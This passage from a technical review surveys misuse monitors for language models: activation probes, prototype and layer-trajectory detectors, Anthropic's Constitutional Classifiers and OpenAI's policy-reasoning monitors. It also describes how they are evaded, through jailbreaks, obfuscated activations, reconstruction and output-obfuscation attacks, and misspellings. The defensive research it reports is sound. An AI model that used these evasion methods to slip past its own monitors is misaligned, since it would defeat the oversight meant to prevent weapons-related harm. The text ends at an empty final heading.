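The earlier designs failed on long prompts. The mean missed almost every long attack, and the moving average flagged too much harmless code. An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. It computes a value *v* and a weight *a* for each token from the activations, so important tokens can count for more. But in a very long prompt, the small weights of all the harmless tokens add up and dilute the signal.

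The researchers fixed this by taking the weighted mean over only ten tokens at a time. They slide this window along the text and keep the highest result:

score = maximum over *t* of (Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ), where both sums cover the ten tokens ending at *t*

The rest of the prompt, however long, can no longer dilute a harmful passage. The full design first transforms the activations with a small neural network, then uses ten sets of weights and values. It handled long texts well despite training only on shorter ones. An ordinary attention probe trained directly on long texts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but its training was 22 times as expensive.

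Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at one that also relies on the highest-scoring tokens and has a weighted error of 2.53%. The sliding window's error was 2.64%, a difference too small to show that either design is better.

The sliding-window probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. It was somewhat less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a weighted error of 2.21%. The paper says one probe outperformed every language model, but its results show that probe with an error of 2.50%, higher than either Gemini model's. The probe also flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, so it is better suited to the first stage of a cascade than to blocking by itself.

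Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the weighted error was lower than for either detector alone. A cascade that used Flash less also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are.

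The new probe design largely solved only one change of input, long prompts. It still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the disguised ones, about twice as many as Flash. But on a list of published jailbreaks, it missed 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%.

### Distances to prototypes

A probe doesn't have to rely on a single layer. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, combine several layers in a detector they first released in 2025. At each layer, they average the last-token activations of all harmful training prompts to get a harmful prototype, and do the same for the harmless prompts. A new prompt is more likely to be harmful if its activations *h* are closer to the harmful prototype. The distance to a prototype *μ* is

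d(*h*, *μ*) = √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Dividing by it gives less weight to differences in activations that vary a lot among prompts of the same class. If one activation typically varies by 10 and another by 1, a gap of 5 counts as half a unit of distance in the first and five units in the second.

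Both prototypes in a layer share one Σ, so the boundary between "closer to harmful" and "closer to harmless" is flat. Within a single layer, the method is therefore a linear probe with the weights

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless)

The detector turns the distances at each layer into a probability of harm, then adds up the probabilities using learned weights. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero, leaving only the most useful layers. These were mainly the middle layers in Mistral-7B and the layers near the end in OLMo2-7B.

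The researchers trained the detector on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's own data, and tested it on eight collections: Aegis, HarmBench, OpenAI's moderation set, SimpleSafetyTests, ToxicChat, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and XSTest. The detector's average F1 was 90.2 with OLMo2-7B as the main model, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard. It scored slightly below WildGuard with the three other main models of similar size. Most of the gain over a simpler version came from the distance measure. For OLMo2-7B, replacing ordinary distance in the last layer with the formula above raised F1 from 83.6 to 89.4, and using several layers added 0.7 points.

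The detector achieved competitive results with about 1,000 training examples, so a provider could quickly adapt it to a new rule. When it blocked the prompts it flagged, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies to 16% of harmful prompts, down from 78%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%.

### Following harmfulness from layer to layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses the same kind of weights but tracks how the result changes from layer to layer. At each layer, it computes a direction with the formula for *w* above, then measures how closely the last token's activations align with it, using the cosine of the angle between the two, which runs from −1 to 1. For harmful prompts, the cosine typically starts near zero, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends above 0.4. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero or fluctuates.

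Their detector, HERALD, summarises this curve in seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, how consistently it rises and the layer where it first passes a set level. A network with 288 parameters classifies the result. HERALD learned from WildGuardMix too, and its developers used the same eight test collections, so the average F1 scores allow a rough comparison:

| Main model | Prototypes | HERALD |
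|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.7 |

The prototype detector scores higher on every model, but nobody has run the two detectors side by side, and the studies may have measured performance differently. Mohammad and Bayazıt report an average of 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues report 79.6.

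HERALD's best result is on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, where it scored 98.4 with OLMo2-7B, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model tested. The paper reports a lead with every main model, but HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three, all below the guard's 96.9. WildJailbreak also shares a source with the training data. On the 412 prompts least similar to the training data, HERALD's lead over the best guard shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9.

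The shape of the curve improves detection. Using only its final value lowered the average F1 on OLMo2-7B from 89.3 to 87.8, and the score on WildJailbreak from 98.4 to 96.3. Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation, that a jailbreak hides its purpose and so the model identifies it only gradually, is less convincing, because in their own measurements on Llama the signal appears earlier for jailbreaks (around layer 7) than for direct harmful requests (around layer 14). Since early layers mostly process the surface form of a text, the detector may be responding to the unusual wording of jailbreaks.

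### Are probes harder to fool?

A disguised request can get past a text classifier because the classifier is separate from the main model, which may decode text that a smaller classifier cannot. A probe reads the main model's own activations. An attacker must therefore make those activations look harmless while still having them lead the model to write the harmful answer, and these two goals seem to conflict.

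This argument assumes that the model can't comply without the signal the probe detects. One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments suggests otherwise. They took jailbreak prompts that Llama normally refused and removed the harm direction from its activations at one layer. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. The direction seems to contribute to refusal, and the model could still comply without it.

Typing errors provide more evidence that a probe's score can change when the model's interpretation does not. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added a few ordinary errors to each prompt, changing 3.3 characters on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, the recall of a probe on the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. They also compared models' replies to clean and misspelled prompts, including some with far more errors, and found that the models had interpreted the request the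 same way in about 95% of cases.

A spelling error changes the activations sharply at the affected token, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. The researchers therefore append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, apply the probe at the end of it, and remove the text before the model replies. Retrained for this position, the probe had a recall of 98.7% on the misspelled prompts. Probes that combine all tokens lost at most 0.5 points to these errors without the added text, but the best of them lost almost 4 points when errors ran through the whole prompt.

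### Surface patterns and unfamiliar inputs

Probes can learn to detect length or phrasing instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish one collection of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts, and using larger main models did not help.

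To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly in the combinations tested. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

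Any difference between the two training collections was enough to tell them apart, so these probes had little chance to learn anything better. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a fairer test with 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent processes. Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful sample scores higher than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 on datasets represented in training to 0.912 on held-out ones. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

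A classifier could also identify a sample's dataset from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy. This helps to explain the drop, since a probe can score well on familiar data by recognising the dataset. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as removing the directions that identify the dataset or giving some samples more weight. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the dataset directions made the probe worse, probably because they overlap with the ones that indicate harm.

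The choice of training data seems to matter more than the number of sources. Fomin's probe caught only 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench after training on all the other datasets. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the same Llama model but trained only on WildGuardMix. Their detector reached an F1 of 99.6 on HarmBench, and an older, simpler activation-based method reached 95.2 with the same model and training data. Both also scored above 90 on XSTest, which would be impossible with the false positive rates that Wang and colleagues found. Probes can therefore avoid relying on surface patterns, but a provider can't assume that a probe will work on a kind of attack missing from its training data.

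Although probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, they can catch attacks that a guard model misses. Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard at similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard). Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, while the probe caught 65%. But the probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and 53% of instructions hidden in documents, about twice as many as Llama Guard in each case.

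Changing the wording of the appended text can modestly improve detection. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the user's message and tested the probe on unfamiliar datasets with three models. AUC improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of almost 4 points for Llama. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the researchers do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

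### Tests against an attacker who adapts

All these results come from fixed collections of prompts, whereas a real attacker can learn from a failed attempt and try again. Kramár and colleagues call their disguised attacks adaptive, but a language model rewrote each attack only once, because a more elaborate method that used repeated feedback did no better. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report no test against such an attacker in their main results. Mohammad and Bayazıt expect HERALD to be harder to evade because an attacker must control several features of the curve at once, but they tested only one fixed manipulation, which lowered F1 by up to 4.8 points.

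*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) used adaptive attackers to test the claim that probes are harder to fool. The attackers elicited harmful text while evading the probe, two goals that were supposed to conflict, and they kept finding ways past a probe through more than 70 rounds of retraining.

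## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many different questions. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so a person without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to a long series of questions. A jailbreak that works on only one or two of them is much less useful. Anthropic has tested the classifiers against a fixed collection of old attacks and against people paid for finding new ones, which is a harder test.

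### Training classifiers from a constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a document that lists in plain language what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. One version, about chemical weapons, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is long, because without it the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions. It includes phishing and counterfeiting, which count as harmless only because this classifier isn't responsible for them, and other safeguards have to deal with them.

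Anthropic turns the constitution into classifiers in four steps.

1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals that got in by accident.
2. Software varies the wording while keeping the meaning. It translates and paraphrases the examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
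3. A model without refusal training invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers add harmless examples from contractors and fine-tune language models on the whole collection.

When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting and labelling real conversations. The drawback is that the training attacks are variations on techniques that somebody has already described.

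The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier examined the prompt before Claude replied, and was also trained on prompts that tried to set up a code for the reply. The output classifier processed only the reply. It computed a score after every token, and the system stopped the reply if the score passed a threshold.

The output classifier had to act on unfinished replies, but each of its training labels described a complete one. Sharma and colleagues first trained the classifier's score at each token to match the label. They then gradually switched to training the highest score so far to match it, since one score above the threshold is enough to end a reply. To check whether the classifier stopped replies early enough, they cut off each blocked reply at the token where the score crossed the threshold. In 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would already have received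 harmful material.

### Results of the first generation

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). About 183 people tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per reported jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a single technique that produced all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked innocent or by eliciting very long answers that scored points through volume. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

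Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary that accompanied the paper, gives this version's results on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

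These figures describe a different system from the one that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks. Anthropic tested the practical version with people in February 2025, in a public demonstration with prizes. In one week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could update a deployed system.

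Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random sample of prompts from the bounty. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, which suggests that the two often failed on different prompts.

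### Two weaknesses and the exchange classifier

Further testing uncovered two classes of attack that the paired classifiers handled badly, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits harmful content into parts that look harmless separately, and the main model puts them together. In output obfuscation, the user gets the main model to disguise its reply, for example with code words, so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

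Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British government testers found universal jailbreaks in several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response to one of them, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers had classifier scores, internal documentation and unguarded models to practise on, none of which an ordinary attacker would have.

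Both classes of attack exploit the fact that the input classifier never processes the reply and the output classifier never processes the prompt. If the harm is apparent only from the prompt and reply together, the system can fail even when each classification is reasonable for the text that was classified.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and reply together after each new batch of tokens. They needed no new training method because the existing input classifier worked well when given both. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model now processed the replies.

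To compare the systems, the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are so small that a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally vulnerable. The time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Four attacks on the old design answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

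### How a cascade changes cost and precision

Anthropic next used a cascade to reduce the computation the exchange classifier needed. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples.

If the second stage costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost of a cascade is

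cost = *c* + *e*

where *c* is the cost of the first stage and *e* is the share of conversations that it escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model with about a third of the second stage's cost screened everything and escalated about 10%. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little more. The first stage had to become cheaper.

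A cascade can also raise precision. In the earlier example, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% flagged 95 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million and about 5,000 harmless ones, for a precision just under 2%. Suppose a second detector, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, examines only the flagged conversations. If the two detectors err independently, the second flags about 90 of the 95 harmful conversations and 100 of the 5,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 47%, even though the second detector has a higher false positive rate than the first. Recall falls from 95% to about 90%, because a harmful conversation is now caught only if both detectors flag it.

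The independence assumption is doubtful. Those 5,000 harmless conversations all resembled harmful ones closely enough to trigger the first detector. They might include toxicology homework, a novel about a poisoner and a chemist's question about storage. A second detector with similar training would probably flag far more than 2% of them, and precision falls quickly as the overlap grows:

| Share of the first detector's wrong flags that the second repeats | Wrong flags left | Precision |
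|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 500 | 15% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 2% |

Overlap between the two detectors' errors matters much less for harmful conversations. If each detector misses five of 100 harmful conversations, the cascade's recall is 95% when they miss the same five and 90% when they miss different ones. Recall can never exceed that of the first detector, because the second only examines conversations that the first flags. A provider therefore sets the first detector's threshold low and accepts many false alarms from it. To learn the cascade's true precision, the provider has to test the second detector on conversations that the first has flagged, or measure the whole cascade at once.

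### The 2026 version: a probe and an ensemble

In the 2026 version, a linear probe on Claude's activations replaces the small language model as the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The first stage's compute, *c*, is therefore almost zero. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. Anthropic also measured an eightfold reduction.

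The probe runs while Claude writes, so its training raises the same difficulty as the old output classifier's. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't have to call the beginning harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's total over 16 tokens at a time, which smooths out isolated spikes. If *z*ₜ is this average at token *t*, the loss at that token counts with the weight

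*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ), where the sum covers all positions *s* in the exchange

Suppose *z* is −3, −3 and 4 at three points in an exchange where harm appears only at the end. Equal weights would give a large average loss of 2.04, mostly from the harmless beginning. The formula puts 99.8% of the weight on the last point, so the loss is only 0.02. If the whole exchange were harmless, the same values would give a loss of 4.0, since a single confident false alarm is enough to block a reply.

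The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. The attacks got past it about 1.4% of the time, almost as rarely as they got past a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the Haiku-based classifier examines it, and the system combines the two totals:

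*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A combination of detectors like this is called an ensemble. If the probe outputs 2 and the classifier outputs −4, the combined result is −0.7, which gives a score of 0.33. If the classifier outputs 3 instead, the result is 2.45 and the score is 0.92. So when the probe's output is moderately high, the classifier can either lower the final score or keep it high.

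Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, gives two reasons to expect the probe to make it more robust. The first is that internal activations are harder to manipulate than text, which is questionable because adaptive attackers have often evaded probes. The second, that the probe complements the external classifier, has better support. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two agreed less when scoring jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone.

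That finding doesn't justify the independence assumption in the example, because the researchers compared scores on attacks, whereas precision depends mostly on errors in harmless traffic. The final score also includes the probe's total, so the two stages are bound to share some errors. Figures for the complete system don't rely on the independence assumption.

### Results and gaps in the 2026 tests

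Anthropic ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Of every million requests, the probe escalated about 55,000 to the second-stage ensemble, which flagged about 500 and cleared the other 99%. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example, precision would be at most 20%, even if the system caught all 100.

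The next table compares the four designs. Anthropic rebuilt the first-generation system for this purpose, and computation is relative to that system.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
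| Probe and ensemble | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic says the final system needs about 1% of the computation used to run Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, and the two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

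The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that answered all eight questions. They had found four such attacks on the old design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time. Pooling the three newer designs gives firmer evidence: 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, but the comparison is less exact because the bounty rules and half the questions changed between rounds.

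The bounty participants were also not the strongest possible attackers. Experts working outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, which no participant had managed. Outside testers have since got past the deployed classifiers too, with an attack that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced in February 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack evaded the classifiers on at least 92% of harmful biology prompts in a test at Anthropic. Finding such an attack may still be expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for the later Claude Fable 5, if one exists.

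The tests covered eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, so they do not measure how well the method would work for computer security, where harmful and legitimate requests are often identical. The refusal rate of 0.05% is also an average over all traffic. Most people never ask about toxic chemicals, so the rate could be much higher for chemists and biologists.

Bugs in the surrounding software can also undermine good classifiers. During the bounty on the prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

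### How jailbreaks affect the quality of the answers

Getting past the classifiers doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A model that has to decode a disguised request and disguise its reply has a harder task than one that answers a plain question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

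If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%, the share of its accuracy that it lost. Marking answers about bombs requires expertise, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics.

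Cunningham and colleagues found similar variation in two attacks that evaded the first-generation classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

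Stronger classifiers might force attackers to use disguises that make a model's answers less accurate, but Zhu and colleagues found that this loss was much smaller in the strongest model they tested than in the weakest. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of questions, mainly about biology. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they tested ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. One reason is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot.

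These averages include many jailbreaks that the classifiers block. Among those that often evaded the classifiers, some elaborate ciphers reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, so the hoped-for trade-off exists for certain attacks. But the attack that UK AISI announced lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and versions that were better at evading the classifier did not lower accuracy more.

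Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. The loss was larger for questions that need reasoning than for those that need only recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice results may therefore understate how hard it is to use a jailbroken model for a long project.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how small losses at each step can add up over a long project. If a project has 50 steps and full answers give the attacker a 95% chance of completing each one, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that with the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers, with a 50% chance of success, for the rest. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of finishing falls to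 about two in a million. The exact figure is unreliable because the model treats the steps as independent and ignores the possibility of correcting mistakes.

If a jailbreak lowers the same model's chance of success at each step by only 2%, from 95% to about 93%, the model has almost a 3% chance of completing every step. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that it is safe to release.

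## OpenAI's monitors that reason from a written policy

OpenAI's main monitor is a language model that is given its rules as text each time it examines a conversation, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Anthropic's classifiers instead learn their rules in training, from examples generated with the constitution. Because OpenAI's monitor is slow, a faster classifier first selects the conversations that need it.

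In April 2025, *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025) reported the first version, a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for prompts about biological and chemical threats. It protected o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and run code, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, that decision activated the safeguards for this level of risk. The monitor now also covers cybersecurity.

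### Topic first, then policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current design, which has two stages. In the first, several fast classifiers, some of which use the main model's activations, check only whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If any of them flags the conversation, it goes to the second stage, where a model called the safety reasoner determines which category in OpenAI's list of threats the reply belongs to, if any. The system blocks the reply if that category is high-risk.

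Suppose a student asks how a vaccine trains the immune system. The topical classifiers flag the question as biology, the safety reasoner classifies the answer as outside every forbidden category, and the student receives it. The safety reasoner doesn't check a question about a film, because the topical classifiers don't flag it.

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade estimates harm, whereas OpenAI's first stage estimates the topic. Topic is probably easier to detect, since a request for one innocent-looking step of a weapons project is still recognisably about biology. But every harmless question on the topic also goes to the second stage, which uses more compute. A request that hid its topic from the first stage would also get past the whole system, because the safety reasoner would never run.

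For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the main model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the reply for a separate check, then blocks it or lets it continue. A false alarm from the activation classifier therefore briefly delays the reply instead of blocking it.

### A policy that developers can rewrite

A classifier with a fixed policy computes its verdict from the text alone:

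verdict = *f*(text)

The policy is built into *f*, so changing it means training a new *f*. OpenAI's reasoner takes the policy as a second input:

verdict = *f*(policy, text)

Outsiders can examine this mechanism in gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that label text under whatever policy the developer supplies. The text can be a user's message, a reply or a whole chat, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. Each model returns its reasoning and a conclusion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that uses the policy as the system message and adds a short instruction telling the model to end its reply with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

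The earlier request for a program that reports which servers on a list run software with a known flaw could violate one company's policy and be safe under another's. A public chatbot's policy might forbid scanning machines unless the user has shown that they control them. The model might then reason that the listed servers belong to several unrelated organisations and that the user mentions no permission, so the request is a violation. A security firm's internal policy might allow such programs because its staff work under contract with the servers' owners, so the same request would be safe. A fixed classifier would give the request the same score for both companies, and they could only set different thresholds.

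Llama Guard also takes its list of categories as input, but it gives its verdict immediately. A model that reasons first has more chance to work through a policy with conditions and exceptions. The written reasoning may also show the policy's maintainers which clause the model misapplied, though it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its verdict.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* traces the design to an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning to label content under a policy, rewarding consistent judgements. OpenAI can change the tool's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often starts new models with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns how people use them.

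### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI tested the models on two public collections of prompts and reported the F1 scores in the full paper, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

| Model | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Internal safety reasoner | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 79.8 | 81.0 |
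| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The last two rows show the models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard. The extra training added between 2.5 and 4.2 points, and the smaller version ended up as accurate as the larger one. But the scores are not clearly better than those of Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard with 8 billion parameters, which scored 81.3 and 82.8 on the same collections in its looser mode, although its developers ran their tests separately. Both collections contain ordinary moderation material, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would apply a policy on weapons or computer intrusion.

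OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model can take a lot of time and computing power. Developers can control how much it uses by choosing low, medium or high reasoning effort.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends monitors that reason from a written policy for subtle material, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. Such monitors also suit new kinds of harm, since a developer can write a rule before anyone has collected examples. For a familiar harm with plenty of labelled data, a trained classifier is probably the better choice.

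### What the monitors block in the GPT-6 family

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's risk framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also rated the two GPT-6.2 models it released in November "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High", the level below, in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are below Critical in cybersecurity and use the safeguards of the previous generation, GPT-5.6.

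The monitors block some dual-use help that the main model's own training would allow. In cybersecurity, this includes help with large automated searches for vulnerabilities and with attacks that chain several flaws together, unless the user belongs to a trusted access programme. In biology and chemistry, it includes help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries more about persistent probing than about one harmful reply getting through.

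OpenAI trains the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests. In tests without the monitors, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to the most severe biology prompts, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower than Sol for not refusing harmless biology prompts, at 0.978 compared with 0.989.

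### Tests of the complete system

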